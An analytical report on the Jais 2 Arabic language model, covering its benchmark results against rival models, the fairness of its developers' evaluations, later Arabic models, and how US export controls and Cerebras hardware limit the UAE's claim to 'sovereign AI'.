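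Jais 2's results on Islamic knowledge are less even. Across five tests, Qwen2.5 72B scored 76.29% and Jais 2 70B scored 75.99%. Jais 2 was ahead on rituals, history and general jurisprudence, but on inheritance law it scored 39.10% to Qwen's 54.60%.

Inheritance questions require calculation as well as knowledge. If a man leaves a wife, a son and a daughter, the wife receives 1/8 and the son receives twice the daughter's share of the remainder, so he gets 7/12 and she gets 7/24. With more relatives, the model must first work out which of them exclude others from inheriting. Qwen is also better at mathematical word problems in English, so weaker reasoning is a plausible reason for Jais 2's low score, although the developers didn't test this.

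A similar weakness appears in the cuisine test, which has 1,597 questions. Jais 2 70B leads overall, with 79.02% against 75.67% for Llama 3.3, and is by far the best of the large models at identifying a dish's region. But although Jais 2 is promoted for its cultural depth, it scored 50% on whether a recipe fits religious rules about food and fasting, while Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 82.6%. The category is small, apparently 92 questions judging by the percentages, but Gemma still answered about 30 more of them correctly.

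On four broader tests of Arab culture, including DialectalArabicMMLU, the 70B model averages 69.64%, just ahead of Qwen at 68.56%. The 8B model averages 57.31%, third in its class. On ArabCulture, one of the four tests, the 8B model scores 52.37%, well below the 71.21% of the 13B model in Inception's 2024 family.

### English and following instructions

On 12 English tests, the 70B model averages 66.61%, behind Llama 3.1 70B at 69.47% but ahead of Qwen2.5 72B at 65.24%. This is a respectable result given how much less text the developers trained it on. The 8B model averages 58.19%, ninth of 16 in its class, so there are better choices for anyone who needs a small model mainly for English.

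The developers also tested whether the models follow precise instructions in Arabic, such as keeping to a set length or avoiding a certain word, which a program can check. In their table, the 70B model met every requirement in 66.58% of prompts, about the same as Qwen (67.33%) and better than Llama 3.3 (58.17%). The accompanying text gives 62.87% for the 70B model, with no explanation for the difference.

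### How fair the comparisons are

For some of these tests, the developers fine-tuned Jais 2 on the training portions of MADAR, QADI and several summarisation collections, then tested it on other portions of the same collections. This is a normal way to evaluate a specialised system, but it favours Jais 2 over models without that training.

The effect can be large in summarisation, which the developers scored with ROUGE, another measure of overlap with a human-written text. The 70B model scored 31.18, and the next open model outside the Jais 2 family scored 13.88. GPT-5 scored 10.31, lower than some models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Jais 2 has probably learned the length and style of the reference summaries. Readers might well prefer GPT-5's summaries, but ROUGE does not measure reader preference.

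The partners also wrote some of the tests. MBZUAI created one of the Islamic question sets and supplied MMLU-HT to the leaderboard, and the developers built the Arabic instruction test. That test's first author, El Filali, is also the first author of AraGen, so AraGen may not be fully independent either. Deliberate favouritism seems unlikely, because the developers report several losses on tests that they or their associates wrote. Still, people who build both a test and a model tend to apply the same idea of what matters to both.

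Some rivals scored low most likely because they answered in a form that the scoring programs could not read. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 5.26% on the five-option cuisine test, far below the 20% that guessing would give. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b averaged 28.58% on OALL2, although it solved 93.10% of the English mathematics problems. Gemma 3 27B scored about 10 BLEU on translating formal Arabic into English in one collection, but averaged about 35 on translating dialects into English in FLORES. The closest competitors, Llama and Qwen2.5, don't seem to have had this problem on the main tests, so the scores at the top of the tables are more trustworthy than those at the bottom.

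A more serious limitation is that most of the rivals tested date from 2024 or early 2025. In December 2025, the first version of *HELM Arabic* (2025), an independent ranking by the research centre Stanford CRFM, had four open multilingual models in its top ten: Qwen3 235B, Qwen3-Next 80B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek v3.1. The Jais developers tested none of them. Three are much larger than Jais 2, but Qwen3-Next is about the same size, so it is unproven that Jais 2 is even the best open model of its size. HELM Arabic can't show whether it is, because the ranking did not include Jais 2 and its newest Arabic-specific models dated from October 2024. In June 2026, its organisers also reported a bug in that first version.

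Closed models appear only in the developers' translation and summarisation tables. On MADAR translation they are well ahead, with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaging 20.30 and GPT-5 19.16, against about 13 for Jais 2 70B. On FLORES, from dialects into English, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 41.6, Jais 2 39.4 and GPT-5 37.0. Jais 2 can therefore compete with some closed models on some tasks, but the developers, who ran no closed models on OALL2 or AraGen, had no basis for calling it the most capable Arabic model of all.

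### Results since December 2025

Few outside teams seem to have published results for Jais 2. The most useful evidence comes from *Alyah* (Alkaabi, Alzubaidi, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,173 questions about Emirati expressions, customs, poetry and heritage from native speakers. Its team also builds TII's competing Falcon models for Arabic, so they had no reason to favor Jais. *Alyah* lists Jais 2 70B as the highest-scoring large model, followed by Jais 2 8B and ALLaM-7B.

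This is good evidence that Jais 2 understands Emirati Arabic, but *Alyah* gives no scores for either Jais 2 model. The best score in its tables is 82.18%, for TII's own Falcon-H1-Arabic 7B, and it is unclear whether either Jais 2 model beat that.

TII released the Falcon-H1-Arabic models four weeks after Jais 2 and also claimed the lead. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 75% for the 34B model and 71.7% for the 7B on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, and describes the 34B model as a new state of the art. It does not mention Jais 2. TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* says the 34B model ranks first on the leaderboard.

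Jais 2's average scores of 79.36% and 72.40% are higher than Falcon's, but the comparison isn't fair because the Jais developers left out one of the seven tasks. TII also used different software, though it says this usually changes a score by less than a point. The 0.7-point difference between the two small models is too small to mean much in any case. On ArabCulture, Falcon's 7B model scores close to 80%, far above Jais 2 8B. The larger Falcon models can also read up to 256,000 tokens at once, 32 times Jais 2's limit, which would matter more than a few leaderboard points to someone working with long contracts.

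Most of the tests so far are multiple-choice, and writing dialect is harder than choosing an answer. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI* reports on a test covering MSA and 13 national dialects. Leading global models picked the culturally appropriate reply around 95% of the time but succeeded only about half the time when they had to write dialect. Emirati was among the hardest dialects. A model specialized in Arabic could still have an advantage in writing dialect, but Jais 2's high scores on multiple-choice tests don't show that it does.

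Newer Arabic models have been released since Jais 2, some by its own developers. In July 2026 Inception42 and Microsoft launched Seraj, an Arabic model for governments and companies, according to Aletihad's *Inception42 launches Seraj to advance Arabic AI for government, enterprise applications* (2026). In September the Saudi company HUMAIN announced humain-m3, which it had commissioned from the AI company MiniMax, as TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) reports. Jais 3 followed in October. Its largest model has more than five times as many parameters as Jais 2 70B and can prepare documents and presentations while keeping its Arabic consistent, according to Aletihad's *جامعة محمد بن زايد للذكاء الاصطناعي" و"إنسبشن 42" تطلقان نماذج "جيس 3* (2026).

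Jais 3 has probably replaced Jais 2 as the best open Arabic-centric model. This inference rests on Jais 3's size, its newer base model and the developers it shares with Jais 2, because there still seems to be no published set of scores that covers Jais 2, Jais 3 and Falcon-H1-Arabic.

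## What "sovereign AI" means for the UAE, and G42's ties to the United States and China

In the strict sense, sovereign AI is AI that a state or its institutions can build, run and govern without another state's permission. For a language model, the state or its institutions need control over the weights, the training data, the chips, the data centers and the law that applies there, as well as people who could build the next version. The UAE has some of these for Jais 2 but not others.

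Companies that sell AI equipment tend to use the term more loosely. In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, Cerebras (2026) defines sovereign AI as systems that a nation develops, controls and manages, or systems meant to further its public interests. The second part of this definition could cover almost any AI system a government pays for, including an American chatbot that a ministry rents to answer tax questions.

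Cerebras's launch post, *Jais 2*, calls the model "a blueprint for sovereign AI" and ends by inviting other nations to work with the company on their own models. So the phrase is partly a sales pitch, and the strict definition is more useful for judging Jais 2.

### What the UAE wants from a sovereign model

Preslav Nakov of MBZUAI told Khaleej Times that sovereign Arabic models ensure "representation, cultural fit, and reliability" for the region and let the Arab world "lead rather than follow". He said models developed elsewhere treat Arabic as "a peripheral addition". The developers' technical report, *Jais 2*, similarly describes a model made "in the Arab world for the Arab world" as part of an effort to build up the region's AI capability.

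Most of these reasons concern language and culture, and they don't require the UAE to own any chips. A model trained in California on the right texts could represent Emirati Arabic as well as one trained in Abu Dhabi. "Reliability" could mean a supply that no foreigner can cut off, but since it appears next to "cultural fit", it more likely means answers that Arabic speakers can trust.

Leading rather than following is closer to an industrial ambition, and the UAE's spending is consistent with that ambition. When Cerebras and G42 announced their first joint supercomputer in July 2023, they noted that the UAE had been the first country to appoint a minister for AI and had then made "massive investments", including the founding of MBZUAI. This spending suggests that the government wants an AI industry as well as models that are good at Arabic, but Nakov did not give that as a reason for building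 Jais 2.

Cerebras also says in its launch post that Jais 2 proves a country can build national-scale AI "without reliance on GPU megaclusters", meaning huge installations of the graphics processors that Nvidia and others sell. Using Cerebras chips instead made the UAE less dependent on GPUs but no less dependent on the United States, since Cerebras, like Nvidia, is a Californian company.

### Weights, data and people

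The weights are the easiest part of sovereign AI, because anyone who has downloaded Jais 2 can keep running it under its Apache 2.0 licence, and no government can recall the copies. Any other country, including Egypt and China, can run the model on its own machines just as the UAE can.

The UAE, unlike Egypt, can decide what goes into the model. The developers chose the Arabic training texts, which they haven't published, and wrote the rules for how Jais 2 should answer questions about territorial disputes and other political subjects. This control is probably the most substantial sovereignty the project gives the UAE. An Egyptian ministry could fine-tune the weights to change the model's behaviour, but it would start from choices that a team in Abu Dhabi and California had already made.

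Control of the data is limited in practice. Cerebras says in its prospectus that training a customer's model "necessarily involves transmission and use of certain data on our systems". This matters little for Jais 2, since much of its training text came from the public web, but it would be a serious concern for a government that wanted to train a model on court files or medical records.

Cerebras staff worked on Jais 2 as researchers, and the company advertises help with customers' models as a service. The UAE partners may need that help less now. MBZUAI and Inception42 seem to have made Jais 3 without Cerebras as a co-developer, which suggests that they have enough skilled staff themselves, though some of those staff may well work in the university's Silicon Valley and Paris offices.

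### Where the computers stand and who owns them

The developers trained Jais 2 on two supercomputers, Condor Galaxy 1 and Condor Galaxy 2, each made of 64 Cerebras CS-2 machines. The technical report describes the supercomputers as "built in partnership with G42".

Cerebras runs Condor Galaxy 1 in Colovore's data centre in Santa Clara, California. In their 2023 announcement, Cerebras and G42 said that Cerebras would operate it "under U.S. laws", so that adversary states could not use it.

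The second machine is probably in the United States too, since the same announcement placed it there. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems debuts powerful Condor Galaxy supercomputer to rival Nvidia* (2023) listed Austin, Texas, and Asheville, North Carolina, as the planned sites for the next systems. The companies had begun building the second machine by November 2023, according to Industry Today's *Cerebras and G42 Complete 4 exaFLOP AI Supercomputer* (2023).

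G42 probably owns the first three systems, at least in part, because it seems to have paid for them. *AI Chip Challenger Gains Traction* reports that G42 signed a $100 million contract covering all three, while SiliconANGLE put the cost of the first one alone at more than $100 million. But G42 and Cerebras described the project as a partnership and sold access to the first system together, so it is unclear who legally owns the systems.

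For sovereignty, the location of the machines matters more than who owns them. During training, a separate memory unit holds all the model's parameters and sends them layer by layer to the 64 processors, which work out the adjustments and send them back. Until the developers copied out the finished weights, the working version of Jais 2 existed on equipment that an American company ran, at least partly in California. A US court order or a change in American law could have stopped the training even if G42 owned every machine. The United States no longer had that power once the weights were copied out, at least over Jais 2.

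This arrangement wasn't unusual for G42. In 2024 it had about four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to the headline of Semafor's *G42's US compute 4x higher than in the UAE*.

Cerebras runs the chat service's 70B model on a cluster of its newer CS-3 machines, but its launch post doesn't give the location. In May 2026 the company was leasing data-centre space in the United States and Canada and expanding to other countries. If the service runs from North America, a question typed in Abu Dhabi crosses the Atlantic to be answered. Cerebras says one risk of its data centres is that local authorities may seek access to customer accounts for law enforcement. A ministry worried about this could download the weights and run the model in the UAE instead, but it would be much slower.

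### The American licences

Installing the same machines in Abu Dhabi requires permission from the US Department of Commerce. Since October 2023, its Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to export certain advanced chips, including components of Cerebras's systems, to a list of countries that includes the UAE. Exporters also need a licence to send them to a firm in any country if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the most restricted countries, which include China.

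Cerebras has obtained licences to export its CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to G42 and MBZUAI in the UAE. Cerebras still described the CS-4 as "future" in May 2026, so its inclusion suggests that American officials expected the relationship to last. The licences require both the seller and the buyer to meet what Cerebras calls "rigorous" security and compliance conditions, meant to prevent abuse and the diversion of chips to anyone else. If either side breaks these conditions, the government can revoke the licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines.

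Training on a computer in California is a different matter, because nobody exports the chips. The developers could use Condor Galaxy from abroad as a cloud service. American officials and legislators have been trying to bring this kind of access under control as well, and Cerebras was watching two proposals in May 2026:

- **A rule proposed in January 2024** would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have to report a foreigner who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.
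- **The Remote Access Security Act**, a bill in Congress, could affect outsiders' access to computers such as Cerebras's.

Jais 2 is unlikely to be useful to hackers, but a much stronger successor might be. Training such a model in the United States could then bring reporting requirements or stricter measures.

American policy has also changed quickly. In January 2025 the Bureau published a worldwide system for controlling the spread of AI chips, then announced that it would not enforce that system and would write new rules. Sixteen months later, Cerebras was still telling investors that details of the new rules were unavailable. This uncertainty may be nearly as much of a problem as a refusal for a government planning data centres that take years to build.

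G42 has tried to widen its choice of chip suppliers. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, told Semafor that the company has "the ability to be agnostic" about chips, and it made deals with Qualcomm and AMD in 2024. Having more suppliers helps with prices and shortages, but both companies are American, so G42 would still depend on US export decisions.

### How much Cerebras depends on Abu Dhabi

Cerebras has also depended on G42, which supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*, and 85% for the whole year. In 2025 G42's share fell to 24%, but MBZUAI accounted for another 62%. Cerebras treats G42 and MBZUAI as related parties, an accounting term for organisations under common control or with significant influence over each other. Together they provided 86% of its 2025 revenue, or about $439 million, compared with about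 $247 million from G42 in 2024.

The shift towards the university continued in 2026. Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report, lists two related customers that supplied 63% and 11% of revenue. It doesn't name them, but the larger customer's share of unpaid bills at the end of 2025 matches the figure Cerebras had given for MBZUAI. The other is almost certainly G42.

The same accounts offer some evidence that the computers G42 and MBZUAI buy may be moving from the United States to the UAE. In the first quarter of 2025, G42 supplied 64% of Cerebras's revenue, but Cerebras billed only about 25% of its sales outside the United States, so most of G42's purchases must have been billed to American addresses. A year later, Cerebras billed 64% of its sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, almost exactly MBZUAI's share of revenue. Billing addresses are weak evidence of where hardware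 ends up, though, and some of the money was for services.

G42 could also buy $335 million of shares in Cerebras, its supplier, under an agreement that would take its stake above 5%, according to Constellation Research. The agreement led to a US national security review, which delayed Cerebras's stock market listing, as Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports. Cerebras had first filed for the listing in September 2024. It withdrew that filing in October 2025 and filed again in April 2026, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). It completed the IPO on 15 May 2026.

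G42 and MBZUAI together provided 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. This gave them a lot of influence over the company and gave Cerebras a strong reason to want the UAE's export licences to continue, but Cerebras could not grant those licences itself. The two customers' influence is also shrinking. At the end of March 2026, Cerebras had $25 billion of contracted work still to deliver, much of it for OpenAI. That work is spread over several years, but it is worth 57 times what G42 and MBZUAI spent in 2025.

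### The worry about China

The American conditions exist largely because some officials fear that technology sold to G42 could reach China. Tom's Hardware's *China could have access to the largest AI chips ever made* links the CIA's suspicion of the company to Condor Galaxy, which was then planned as nine supercomputers, with the first three in the United States and six more around the world. The agency was worried about those six. The article attributes the suspicion to the CIA as a whole, which makes it hard to assess. A suspicion about what might happen is also not evidence that G42 passed any Cerebras technology to a Chinese company.

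The distinction between the two groups of machines makes sense because Cerebras can see who is using the computer in Santa Clara and block their access. In a foreign data centre, someone could in principle move the chips or let a Chinese customer use them remotely, and American officials would have to rely on inspections and the operator's honesty.

Those who favour selling chips to the UAE have two main arguments. One is that American operation and licence conditions make misuse difficult, as the companies' assurance about adversary states was meant to show. The other is that refusing to sell could backfire. Cerebras warns in its prospectus that licensing requirements may encourage customers to look elsewhere, "including semiconductor suppliers based in China, Europe, and Israel". By this reasoning, it is safer for G42 to buy American chips under American supervision than Chinese chips without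 it. Cerebras gains from this argument, but the argument's strength depends on whether Chinese suppliers could offer G42 enough good chips.

The same document gives some support to the case for caution. Cerebras tells investors that it can't ensure that its compliance procedures are "fully effective", or that third parties outside its control have obeyed the rules. Most prospectuses include warnings like this, so it isn't an admission that anyone broke them. But it accurately describes a weakness in the controls, because revoking a licence or fining a company punishes a leak only after it has happened, when the chips or computing time may already have gone to someone else.

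G42's strongest reassurance to the United States is where its computers were in 2024. If about four fifths of its capacity was on American soil that year, American authorities could easily reach most of what it had bought. That reassurance will weaken if MBZUAI's large purchases are now going to Abu Dhabi.

Jais 2 itself adds very little to the risk. A Chinese company can legally download the weights, and better Chinese models were already available when Jais 2 came out. The dispute is about the chips and expertise behind the model.

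### Whether dependence defeats sovereignty

If the United States revoked every licence and closed Condor Galaxy to foreign users, UAE institutions could still run Jais 2 on computers they already have, fine-tune it, and change its rules on political topics. But the UAE could no longer train a replacement in the same way. The fast version of the chat app might also disappear, depending on where it runs and who maintains the machines.

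The need for American approval limits, but does not eliminate, the UAE's sovereignty over Jais 2. The UAE can run and govern the model without anyone's permission, but it could not have built it without American consent, and the strict definition of sovereign AI includes building the model. This limit matters more the faster models become outdated. Jais 2 was the newest Jais model for only ten months, and a permanent right to use a model is less valuable when the next one is much better.

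A defender of the "sovereign" label could fairly argue that sovereignty is a matter of degree, since hardly any country passes the strict test. Constellation Research notes that Cerebras relies on a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, so even an American model trained on its chips depends on a foreign supplier. But the UAE is in a weaker position than the United States, because the United States can stop the UAE from getting the chips and the UAE has no comparable power in return.

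The limits may not matter much for the aims that Nakov described, because Arabic speakers already have the model and nobody can take it back. They matter far more for the UAE's ambition to lead in AI, because a leader has to keep training new models, and the UAE still needs chips that another government can withhold.
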